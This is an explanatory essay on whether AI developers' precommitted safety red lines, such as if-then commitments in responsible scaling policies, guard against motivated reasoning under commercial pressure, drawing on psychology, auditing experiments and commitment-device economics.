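# Precommitted red lines as protection against motivated reasoning under commercial pressure

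## What is a precommitted red line, and what is it meant to prevent?

A precommitted red line is a rule that an AI developer publishes before building the model it will apply to. The rule names a capability or a level of risk and commits the developer to stop work on, delay or withhold any model that reaches it until the developer has met some condition. Developers have published such rules since 2023, mostly for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out large cyberattacks or automate AI research. One reason to write them early is that a company may judge danger less soundly once it has a profitable product ready to release.

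In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model in March and has told customers to expect it in May. Two years earlier, it publicly promised not to release any model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon until outside specialists had tried, and failed, to get such guidance out of it. The test results are mixed. The model beats specialists on a written biology exam, but volunteers who use it for laboratory tasks do only slightly better than volunteers with a search engine. Someone has to decide whether the model has the capability the company had in mind two years ago, and everyone involved knows that a yes would delay the launch past May, because the specialists' trial would take three months.

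Real results can be just as unclear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched on stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. Karnofsky (2026), writing from inside the company, reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, although it had paid for a randomized controlled trial to find out.

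### What a safety framework contains

The promise in the invented case would normally appear in a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and handle severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counted twelve developers that have published a framework. Frameworks differ little in basic structure. Each sets capability thresholds, commits the developer to evaluations (tests of what a model can do) to establish whether a model has crossed one, and specifies what follows if it has.

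A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a response. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a complete model of risk is extremely difficult to develop. Most developers therefore use capability as a stand-in. OpenAI, for example, writes a threat model of the severe harms that could arise in each field it tracks, then sets the threshold at the capability that would meaningfully raise the risk of those harms. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI counts as severe the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

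The response usually takes the form of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. Anthropic's chief executive gave an early, plain example in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), when he said that if a system "exhibits certain dangerous capabilities", Anthropic "will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until "certain safeguards are in place". The company arranged these promises in AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A model would reach the third level, ASL-3, once it became operationally useful for catastrophic misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would then have to ensure that criminals and other non-state groups could not steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up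 a trained model, which anyone could use to run it), and that the released version never gave out the dangerous information, even when leading experts tried to extract it.

Anthropic has since rewritten that policy and dropped the commitment to pause, but similar commitments still exist elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's commitment not to publicly deploy a model that meets its thresholds for weapons proliferation, offensive cyber operations or automated AI research without appropriate safeguards.

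Developers use tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the tests never measure exactly what the threshold describes. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains why for biological and chemical weapons. The ideal experiment would give determined novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group, but nobody can run it. Developers could instead set volunteers laboratory tasks that involve a harmless substitute, or watch where novices most need help from a human expert and build questions from the transcripts. Most often they give the model quick tests that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails these tests presumably can't do the real task, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

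Nick Joseph, then head of training at Anthropic, described this arrangement on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2024. He called the dangerous capabilities red lines and the tests yellow lines, which the company deliberately places well short of the red lines so that it has time to react. When a model crosses a yellow line, the company can conclude that the model is still clearly incapable of the dangerous task, go to the board about a possible mistake in the policy, and write better tests. Alternatively, it can put the precautions into effect. If it has no precautions that work, it should stop training or hold the model back. The company in the invented case has reached this point, with a launch two months away.

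### Red lines and the vocabulary around them

From here on, "red line" means a threshold whose stated response is to stop, delay or withhold until the developer has met a condition. (Joseph used the phrase for the capability alone.) A threshold that calls only for a report or more tests is weaker. Karnofsky's version of the if-then commitment includes a promise to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are late. Companies made similar pledges around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Karnofsky reproduces the key passages. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

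Precommitment means deciding now to restrict or penalise one's own later choices. A commitment device is whatever penalises breaking that decision or makes breaking it impossible. A Ulysses contract, named after the sailor tied to his mast, is a precommitment made by someone who expects to judge badly later and asks others to hold them to the earlier decision.

For a developer, the bad judgement is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it supports a wanted conclusion, usually without noticing. This differs from lying and needs a different remedy. A lying executive knows that the model is dangerous and releases it anyway. An executive engaged in motivated reasoning looks at the two biology results and decides in good faith that the laboratory exercise is more realistic, but would have decided the opposite if the laboratory result had been the alarming one.

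A red line binds a company when it requires something the company would not otherwise have done. If the company in the example would have waited three months for the specialists anyway, it kept its promise but was not bound by it. If it would otherwise have launched in May, the line binds, and the company can escape it by amending or reinterpreting it. An amendment changes the text, for example by replacing "a novice" with "a novice without university training". The company could instead reinterpret the line by deciding that "able to guide" means guiding from start to finish, or that the written examination no longer counts as evidence, and the document would not show the change. Rules entrench a commitment when they make it harder to amend than an ordinary company policy.

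An escape clause differs from both because the company publishes in advance the condition under which it may set the commitment aside. Karnofsky's suggested condition is that a competitor that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model.

### Goals, forecasts and legal limits

Safety frameworks also contain goals, which look much like red lines on the page. In the 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, capability thresholds appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, next to a column of the company's own planned safeguards. Anthropic no longer promises to delay a model until those safeguards exist. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the remaining pressure to meet the goals comes from embarrassment for the company, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. That may be a strong incentive, but a developer that misses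 a goal can still launch on the planned day without breaking its word.

Unlike a red line, a forecast places no condition on release, though a company that expects models with some dangerous capability within two years may hire security staff accordingly. A red line also doesn't depend on predicting the date correctly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Joseph saw this as an advantage because, if he expected a capability in two years and it took ten, the company would not have to bear the most expensive precautions until the capability arrived.

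A legislature or regulator sets a legal limit, and a company's board cannot vote to change it. Zhu describes two sets of rules that have recently brought red lines closer to the law without making them legal limits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, after any material change, to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. These duties cover the document and its revision, while developers still largely choose where to set the line.

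### Where the argument comes from

The public case for such policies began with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post of September 2023. METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that works on evaluations of AI models, asked developers to specify what level of capability they could handle safely with their current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR said a good policy needed limits, protections, evaluation procedures, a planned response (including readiness to pause) and accountability. For accountability, it wanted assurance that developers would not change the policy in a "rushed or opaque way".

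METR also proposed a demanding escape clause. A developer could continue despite the danger if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

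The main reasons METR gave were that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can accept the same conditional promise, that developers learn which safeguards to work on first, and that voluntary policies give the world practice for regulation. Protection against motivated reasoning was not among them. The responses expressed more clearly the idea that early promises constrain later judgement. One reader liked concrete, public measures defined beforehand because they lower the risk of safety standards moving. Others pointed out that companies give up possible future revenue more readily than revenue they already have, which makes the early years the right time to ask for such promises.

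A month later, Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the proposal's intellectual content, made a similar point in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). He valued "concrete thresholds by which concrete actions must be taken" and thought that a vague promise to improve safety later was not enough. Changing Anthropic's new policy required publication and board approval. Christiano thought this would ensure a deliberate decision, but he would have preferred effective independent oversight as well.

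Karnofsky's 2024 paper turned the proposal into a general template for companies and regulators. He had helped METR develop the idea, and he disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic. The benefits he listed were again mostly practical ones, namely a compromise between people with different expectations, a clear target for the designers of evaluations, and a timetable for building safeguards. He doubted that promises companies make voluntarily could hold them back indefinitely when there was a great deal of money to be made.

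Anthropic's staff made a different argument, that a company's wish to launch can get safeguards built. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that the policy puts safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, because missing safeguards would block revenue. Karnofsky calls this a forcing function and holds that it never needed ironclad commitments, only a company that would be embarrassed to fall short. To protect judgement, however, a red line has to hold when the company would most like to find that its model has not reached it. A red line could therefore speed up years of security work and still fail to hold in the final week before a launch.

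In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes people who expect AI companies to do the wrong thing when it matters. They want companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible, because vague and flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky calls this view "fair as far as it goes", but he warns that AI changes fast and a company may end up bound to something that does not serve safety at all.

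### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, the argument has five premises, and it needs all of them.

1. A commercial stake biases judgement at launch. The people who decide whether a finished model has crossed a threshold gain from one of the two answers. The premise is that this changes how they read the evidence, and not merely what they are willing to admit about it.

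2. Judgement made earlier is less biased. This is a comparison, so the earlier judges need not have been impartial. They only had to have less riding on the answer, at a time when no particular model was waiting and a delay had no price attached. *Retroactive if-then commitments*, an online post, carries trust in the earlier view about as far as it will go: its author wants developers to honour the commitments they would have written a few years ago, had anyone asked, such as a pause once models show deceptive behaviour.

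3. Criteria set early are specific enough to constrain the later decision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* offers a usable standard, which is that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a given model has reached the threshold. In the invented case "able to guide a novice" fails it, because two honest evaluators could look at the same results and disagree.

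4. The company does not amend or reinterpret the criteria when they bind. The developer wrote its own red line and can usually rewrite it. A board that may correct a badly designed test may also, by the same procedure, remove an inconvenient one, so the premise concerns what companies do with that power when a launch depends on it.

5. The gain exceeds the cost of deciding with less knowledge. Whoever draws the line two years ahead has not seen the model, the tests that will exist by then or the state of the competition. Christiano called Anthropic's first evaluations "extremely rough and preliminary" even as he praised the company for specifying them. Joseph, explaining why Anthropic had put off defining its higher levels, recalled that people once expected a machine that solved chess to be as smart as a human. A red line drawn on that belief would have held back a chess program.

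## How does a commercial stake bend a judgement about safety?

Premise 1 holds only if wishes can change what people believe, and psychologists long disputed whether they can. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that a smoker may doubt a report on the dangers of smoking simply because he already thought smoking was fairly safe.

Kunda (1990) concluded in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that prior beliefs could not explain the results of all the experiments she reviewed. In one of her own, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Consumption made no such difference among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine.

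### How people reach the answer they want

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They adopt the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, but their desire for the conclusion biases how they build that case.

People with a commercial stake begin by searching for reasons that permit the conclusion they want. Kunda suggested that the wish may only determine which question they ask. Someone who hopes a model is safe asks "is it safe?", and people who test an idea tend to look for instances that fit it. In one experiment, researchers led participants to see introversion as desirable, and those participants recalled their own introverted behaviour more quickly. In the invented case of the company with a May launch, staff might readily recall earlier models that did well in written exams but were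 useless in a laboratory.

People then test unwelcome evidence more strictly. Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed description of a study in which caffeine either worsened or slowed a serious disease. Participants with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound. They had still read the description carefully, since they could tell the study's stronger features from its weaker ones. The staff in the invented case would probably ask whether the biology exam resembles real laboratory work. That is a good question, but they would be biased if they didn't ask an equally hard one about the reassuring result, such as whether the trial had enough volunteers to detect a difference.

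The final step is to stop reasoning, an idea that comes more from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, whose theory Kunda discusses. He held that people "freeze" their reasoning at a point that depends partly on what they want to find. Kunda thought that wanting a particular conclusion could also prolong the search, as a person tried one objection after another until one worked. Either way, people tend to stop once the conclusion they want looks defensible.

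The need for a defensible case also limits the bias. Klein and Kunda showed participants a man who had answered every question correctly in a sample of a history quiz. Participants who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to play with him, and attributed more of his success to luck, but even they rated him above average. A company facing a launch date is therefore unlikely to overlook that a model plainly leads novices through making a weapon. The bias can affect its judgement far more when results are mixed, as they are for the company in the example.

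Expertise gives limited protection. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan wrote that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to this. Kunda suspected that people who badly want to be right but also want a particular answer might end up more biased, because the extra thought helps them find justifications, though nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. In a study of how people judge research on the death penalty, telling participants to be objective made no difference, but the bias disappeared when researchers asked them what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite.

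### Vague criteria leave more room

Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, distinguished the factors people think they should consider in a judgement from those they want to consider but know they should not. In a decision about whether a model can guide a novice, the test results are a proper factor and the launch date is an improper one. Hsee proposed that the improper factor has more influence when the proper ones are ambiguous, or "elastic", and found this effect in two studies in different contexts. He suggested that people were justifying the judgement to themselves, so the effect does not require an audience.

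Vagueness also matters when people report what only they know. *Stretching the Truth*, a later article on the same idea, described four experiments which showed that when people had a motive to shade the facts, the uncertainty in their private information limited how far they went.

The best psychological reason for writing a threshold precisely is that vague terms leave more room for self-serving judgement. Kunda cites a study in which people's tendency to rate themselves above average was stronger for ambiguous traits than for clear ones, and weakened when they had to use a specific definition. A threshold such as "able to guide a novice" is similarly ambiguous. Naming the task, the volunteers' training and the success rate would leave less to interpret.

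Precision would still leave some room for bias. In an article on accounting that Martin summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that stricter accounting standards were unlikely to help much because very little ambiguity is enough to produce bias. The two views are compatible if precision reduces the bias without ending it. But a company that specifies a success rate must still decide whether the volunteers tried hard enough and whether the test was fair, and its stake can influence those decisions instead. A later section discusses experiments that test the remedy more directly by having people fix their criteria before seeing a case.

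### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Auditors face a problem much like the AI developer's. American law requires every publicly traded company to have an outside auditor check its accounts, but the company pays the auditor and can replace it. In the 1990s the large accounting firms also sold consulting and other services, which by 1999 brought in 66 percent of their revenue and 70 percent of their profits.

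Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that deliberate corruption among auditors was probably the exception and unconscious bias much more common. They described how an audit might go bad in steps. An auditor lets through a practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean questioning last year's decision. After a few years the auditor has gone from tolerating the practice to helping hide it. This was a hypothesis, and the paper reported no experiment of its own.

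Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. For the first, they recruited 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems that the official rules did not clearly resolve. Half read that the company had hired them, and the others read that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in it. All of them then said what the right accounting would be and whether the company's own version complied with the rules.

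In one experiment, auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for those working for the investor, a modest difference. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the company, but that difference was not statistically significant. But the manipulation was very weak, since there was no real client and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The participants also had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned auditor bias and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Because every problem was ambiguous, the experiment can't show whether clear rules would have eliminated the difference.

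The second experiment tested whether people believed their own biased answers. Its 112 participants, who were not auditors, worked in groups of four as the buyer of a company, the seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents privately put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although all of them had read the same documents.

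One result fits the argument for red lines less well. The experimenters paid some agents a fixed fee, paid others according to the sale price, and let the clients of a third group reward their agents with future business. How the agents were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates. Even agents with nothing to gain from a high or low price were biased, apparently because they had taken a side. In a third experiment, the experimenters paid every agent the same fixed fee and found the same division between the two sides. The sums were small, so these results do not show that a billion-dollar launch has no effect on judgement. They do suggest that working for a company affects judgement in its own right, and a developer's employees work for the company long before any launch.

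### Why good intentions and disclosure did not help

The agents in these experiments had been asked to be impartial, and they knew that their role had affected them, but they badly underestimated how much. People who correct only for the bias they notice will correct too little. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57 percent of agents bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the experts' value, and only 25 percent were right.

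Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves the audience to correct for the bias. In 2000 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission settled for a rule that made companies reveal what they paid their auditors for consulting. The scandals at Enron and WorldCom followed anyway. In the 2006 paper, Moore and colleagues cite evidence that people find it hard to discount advice even when they know the adviser's interest, and that some advisers give more biased advice after disclosing it. Outsiders already know that an AI developer profits from releasing its models, but that doesn't tell them how much to discount the developer's safety report.

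The 2006 paper proposed mostly structural remedies. An auditor should serve a fixed term during which the client cannot fire it, sell the client nothing else, and assess the accounts itself before approving anyone else's assessment. A red line is a weaker remedy because it only narrows the range of answers a company can defend. The company still has a financial stake in the answer and still decides whether a model has crossed the line.

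Researchers dispute how much of this carries over from the laboratory. The 2006 paper acknowledged that there was only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors damages real audits, and that studies of consulting fees had reached conflicting results. Participants in the later experiments also faced no threat of prosecution, and such a threat might have made them more careful. Nelson, a critic, wanted more data before any reform of the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. None of these studies involved AI developers, for whom the nearest evidence is testimony such as Karnofsky's account of pressure inside Anthropic.

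### Misconduct and honest trade-offs

If executives knowingly hide a dangerous result, a clear red line helps only by giving investigators something definite to check, because a person willing to falsify a test can do so for any threshold. Inspections and penalties are better suited to deliberate concealment, but they do much less to prevent motivated reasoning, as the auditing case shows. In 2000 the SEC's commissioners looked for a memo that would prove deliberate wrongdoing, but an auditor who believes his own opinion never writes such a memo.

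Executives may instead accept that a model is dangerous and release it for reasons they are prepared to state. They might think it will help more people defend against cyberattacks than carry them out. They are trading safety against other goods, and they may be right to do so. A red line would still forbid the release, unless the company had included an escape clause like the one METR proposed. For these executives, the red line only constrains a decision they were competent to make.

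Red lines work best against motivated reasoning, because people who are misreading the evidence but want to keep their word may notice the problem when a fixed criterion contradicts them. However, it is hard for outsiders to distinguish motivated reasoning from an honest trade-off. Someone who wants to launch can easily come to believe in the benefits of launching, and a trade-off that looks honest may rest on a biased estimate of the benefits or the risks.

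### The people who draft the line have a stake too

Premise 2 is that a company judges better when it writes the threshold than when it applies it. One objection is that the company has a commercial interest on both occasions. It may not know in 2024 which model will come near the threshold in 2026, but it knows that a higher threshold will block fewer launches. Its staff could set the threshold high enough to avoid blocking launches and sincerely believe they had put it where the danger starts.

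People seem to judge rules differently when they will have to live under them. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that physicians in one study showed motivated bias when they assessed policies meant to regulate their own conduct. Financial planners showed a stronger form of the same bias, according to Carnegie Mellon University. George Loewenstein, a Carnegie Mellon economist who worked on the study, became curious when he heard objections to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy and wondered how they would sound if they concerned another profession.

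When the SEC proposed in June 2000 to ban auditors from selling a list of other services to their audit clients, the accounting industry persuaded 46 members of Congress to call or write to the SEC's chairman. The SEC backed down, leaving only the disclosure rule. The chairman later called backing down the biggest mistake of his time there.

Elastic justification makes the objection stronger. Kunda found that evidence limits what people can persuade themselves of, and people who draft a threshold two years ahead have very little evidence. No test results exist yet that could contradict their choice, so a wide range of thresholds will look reasonable. On this point, they are in a worse position than the people who later apply the threshold.

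The usual reply is that distant, uncertain consequences influence people less than immediate ones. Moore and colleagues make this general point in the 2010 paper to explain why the threat of prosecution has so little effect on auditors. The client's displeasure is certain and immediate, while punishment is unlikely and years away. For a developer at launch, the revenue is close and the possible catastrophe is remote. Two years earlier both are remote, so the revenue has lost most of its greater influence on the developer's judgement. The accounting firms' behaviour is consistent with this, because the SEC's proposal threatened income they were already earning.

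The reply gives a good reason to expect less bias when thresholds are first drafted, but these studies don't measure how much less. None of the 2010 experiments varied how far off the reward was, and their clearest finding was about taking a side, which a drafter employed by the company has already done. The reply applies best to a first threshold for a capability that no product is close to having. It is weaker later, because a developer that revises its thresholds while selling models and preparing the next one is in much the same position as the accounting firms in 2000.

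## What do commitment devices show about binding one's later self?

Economists studying why people abandon their own plans have looked at how the timing of a reward affects choices. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) gave an early formal account. It opens with the lines from the Odyssey in which Ulysses tells his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

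Strotz considered someone who plans her spending over several years and can reconsider whenever she likes. Even if everything turns out as she expected, she will generally depart from the plan unless she discounts the future at a constant rate. With a constant rate, she gives 1958 the same weight relative to 1957 whether she is deciding in 1956 or in 1957, so she has no reason to change her mind. Strotz supposed that most people instead give extra weight to whatever is closest. As a date approaches, it gains weight relative to later dates, so the plan that looked best a year earlier no longer does.

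Someone who knows she may later abandon her plans can respond in two ways. She can precommit, or she can choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. A developer that doubts it would keep a promise to pause could take the second approach by promising less. Strotz thought precommitment was rarer than one might expect because people are uncertain about the future and will give something up to keep their options open.

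In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, because the other side must then concede instead. He later applied similar reasoning to people who struggle with themselves over cigarettes or drugs. One of his examples was a Denver clinic where cocaine users wrote letters confessing their drug use, which the clinic would mail if they relapsed.

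Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made Ulysses the standard example of binding oneself. Elster did not count a private resolution as binding. He required the earlier decision to set something in motion in the outside world and to be easier to make than the later decision would have been without it. A published red line probably meets the second condition, since a company gives up revenue more easily before it has any. Whether it meets the first depends on what happens outside the company when the company crosses the line.

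### How large a penalty has to be

In 1997 the economist David Laibson reduced Strotz's idea to one extra number, usually written β (beta). A person values anything that happens now in full and multiplies the value of everything later by β. Someone with present bias has a β below 1. (The full model also discounts each further period at a constant rate, which the following example leaves out.)

Suppose a saver can take $100 on 1 June or wait until 1 July for $150, and her β is 0.6. In January both dates are in the future, so she discounts both sums by the same factor and plans to wait. On 1 June the $100 is immediate and keeps its full value, but she still discounts the $150, to $90.

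| When she compares | $100 on 1 June is worth | $150 on 1 July is worth | Her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 60 | 90 | Wait |
| 1 June | 100 | 90 | Take the $100 |
| 1 June, with a $15 penalty for taking the $100 | 85 | 90 | Wait |

To hold her to the plan, the penalty has to exceed $10, the gap between 100 and 90. In general, it has to exceed the immediate reward minus β times the later one. A saver with a β of 0.4 would need a penalty above $40. If she paid the penalty in July instead, it would have to exceed $16.67, because she would discount it along with everything else in July.

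She also has to know herself well enough to choose the right penalty. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) models people who realise that they are impatient but underestimate how much. If the saver believes her β is 0.65, she expects to value the later payment at $97.50 and signs up for a penalty of $3, which looks sufficient. On 1 June, taking the money leaves her $97 after the penalty, and she values the later payment at only $90, so she takes the money. She would have been $3 better off without the commitment. If she believed her β was 0.7, she would expect to wait unaided and would sign nothing.

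In John's model, bad luck such as a lost income can also make it impossible to save. The saver then pays the penalty and gets nothing for it. A larger penalty increases this possible loss, so people who know they are very impatient may sensibly refuse to sign.

### Savers and smokers in the Philippines

Three field experiments on the island of Mindanao tested whether people would accept such restrictions and whether the restrictions worked. In the earliest, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin had a rural bank offer 710 clients an account from which they could not withdraw until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, but 202 clients (28 percent) opened it. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were more likely to open one, which suggests that some of them recognised their bias.

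Clients could not change their goal afterwards. The bank would release the money early only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and it asked for a hospital bill, a death certificate or papers from a local official. In the first six months nobody used these exceptions.

After a year, average savings in the group assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group, a difference equal to roughly 81 percent of what clients had saved before. But half of the accounts never received a second deposit, and only six of the 62 clients who had set a target balance reached it within the year. Another group received the same visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of a restricted account. The average difference between this group and the clients who got the offer was not statistically significant, although those who got the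 offer were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank on a harsher contract. The bank offered 781 smokers an account whose balance would go to charity unless they passed a urine test for nicotine six months later. Only 83 (11 percent) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time, and two-thirds failed the test.

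The offer still helped. At a surprise test after twelve months, when no deposits were at stake, smokers who had received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, which passed at a rate of 9 to 15 percent. The ranges depend on what one assumes about people who did not take the test, including about a third of the sample in the largest wave, whom the bank could not find.

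Even a urine test needed interpretation. Only a reading of zero counted as a pass, a clearer criterion than any threshold for an AI model. But a few test strips turned blue, a colour not on the scale, probably because of a tuberculosis medicine. Giné and colleagues recorded these results as failures, while the bank returned the one affected client's deposit.

John's own experiment let people choose their penalty. Half of her 913 participants were offered an account that required a fixed deposit every week or two, and 27 percent of them accepted. Of those who accepted, 55 percent missed their payments and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of these defaults came immediately after the account opened. Average savings still rose by 429 pesos compared with the control group, even though most of the people who signed up lost money.

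John's preferred explanation for this pattern is that clients chose penalties too small to make them follow through. Bad luck does not explain it well, because it would have stopped some clients halfway, and most either gave up at once or finished. Clients who seemed to understand their own impatience were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. This is a correlation, and her measure of self-knowledge is only a proxy.

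Data-entry workers in another study that John reviews did better. About a third of them chose a contract that halved their pay for the day if they missed a target, and they met it 97 percent of the time. The employer had fixed the heavy penalty, and the workers set themselves cautious targets. But small penalties are sometimes enough. John's review also includes students who chose their own essay deadlines and would lose one percent of the grade for each day late. All of them submitted on time.

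For AI developers, the main lesson about take-up is that agreeing to a commitment is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Most people in these experiments declined. In John's, 42 percent accepted a simple restriction on withdrawals, and fewer accepted a fixed schedule of deposits. The many developers that have adopted safety frameworks may be unusually aware of how a launch will affect their judgement, or they may resemble the savers who found a weak commitment attractive because they underestimated the temptation.

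A commitment can also work when people are free to revoke it. Ashraf and colleagues describe Save More Tomorrow, an American pension plan in which employees agreed to save part of their future pay rises. They could leave by filling in a form, but typically stayed, and their savings rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of income over 40 months. This is encouraging for safety frameworks, which a board can amend. But the employees kept their commitment by doing nothing, whereas for a company shortly before a launch, with customers waiting and staff working towards a date, the easiest course is to go ahead.

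### Investors who plan to stop

Savers and smokers usually know what will tempt them. A developer is more like an investor, who takes a series of risks and sees how each turns out before deciding on the next. Shefrin (2025) treats procrastination and abandoned plans about risk as two forms of the same inconsistency.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) used brokerage data and experiments to compare what people planned before taking a risk with what they did afterwards. An earlier draft (Heimer and colleagues, 2020) reported samples of 190,000 for the brokerage data and 940 for two preregistered experiments. People generally planned to keep taking risks after gains and stop after losses, but they did the opposite, cashing in gains early and taking further risks to recover losses.

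The plan to stop also affected whether people started. They accepted gambles with no expected profit, or even an expected loss, when these were part of a series they thought they could leave. More of them took the risk when the researchers offered to commit them to their original strategy. If developers reason the same way, a red line may make a dangerous project easier to begin, because everyone expects to stop in time. That may be reasonable if something will make the company stop. Otherwise, the company may end up with risks it would have refused at the start.

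### When the later self objects

In Strotz's model the later self learns nothing new, so she can change her mind only because of how she discounts the future. In real life she may also change it because she has learned something, and the difference between these two reasons matters a great deal in psychiatry.

Some people with bipolar disorder write a self-binding directive while they are well. In it, they describe the signs that a manic episode is beginning and ask doctors to treat them at that point, in hospital if necessary, even if they refuse treatment by then. Someone who has lost her savings or job in earlier episodes has good reason to write one. Dutch law recognises such directives, and a court must authorise the compulsory treatment.

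Suppose the signs appear and the patient says she no longer wants the treatment. Her doctor may attribute the refusal to her illness, but she may have learned since writing the directive that the drug dulls her so badly that she would rather risk an episode, or she may be sleeping little because she has a new baby. If doctors accept every reason of this kind, the directive fails exactly when she needs it, but if they accept none, her earlier self can overrule her on matters she didn't know about when she wrote it.

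Doctors partly solve this problem by assessing the patient's capacity, meaning her present ability to understand the relevant information and use it to decide. They don't have to judge whether her decision is wise, and she doesn't have to assess herself. Schelling discussed a harder case, in which a woman asks her doctor before childbirth to withhold anaesthetic whatever she says later, then begs for it during labour. She is in great pain but not deluded, and she now knows how much it hurts. One can argue for honouring either request.

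Strotz had raised the same problem about trusts, asking whether a man's earlier or later wishes should prevail if he sets up an irrevocable trust and then tries to revoke it. He compared a person over time to a series of different individuals and did not think economics could determine which of them was in charge. He suggested letting people bind their future selves as long as the arrangement took effect no sooner than a couple of years later, so that nothing in the plan would be close enough to distort it. The company in the invented case wrote its threshold two years ahead and so would meet this condition, but Strotz made the suggestion only for a world without risk and uncertainty.

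The company's executives resemble Schelling's patient more than the psychiatric patient. People engaged in motivated reasoning can still understand and weigh evidence, so an executive who badly wants to launch would pass any test of mental capacity. Someone who suspects bias has to examine the executive's stated reasons.

In the invented case, staff want to disregard the biology exam because they think it is a poor guide to laboratory work. Their reason deserves more trust if they raised it before they saw the model's score, or if new research has since shown that such exams predict little. It deserves less if the exam's weaknesses were well known when the company wrote the red line. These checks can be wrong, since people sometimes notice a real flaw only when it affects them. They are also of little use if the staff who want to launch apply them.

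### From a person to a company

Strotz wrote that his decision-maker could be a firm or an individual. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) thought earlier work on precommitment had neglected self-control itself. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, they modelled a person as a kind of organisation, in which a far-sighted planner tries to control short-sighted "doers". A company has an advantage over a person such as the saver on 1 June, who can argue only with herself. In a company, a safety team that gains little from a launch can argue with the people who gain a lot.

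But it is also less clear that a company is binding itself when the people who set a red line are not the people it restrains. The staff who wrote a threshold may have left by the time a model reaches it, and the executives who then have to delay the launch may never have agreed to it. A Ulysses contract has authority because the person it restrains once asked for the restraint, so executives who inherit a red line can fairly object that they never asked for it.

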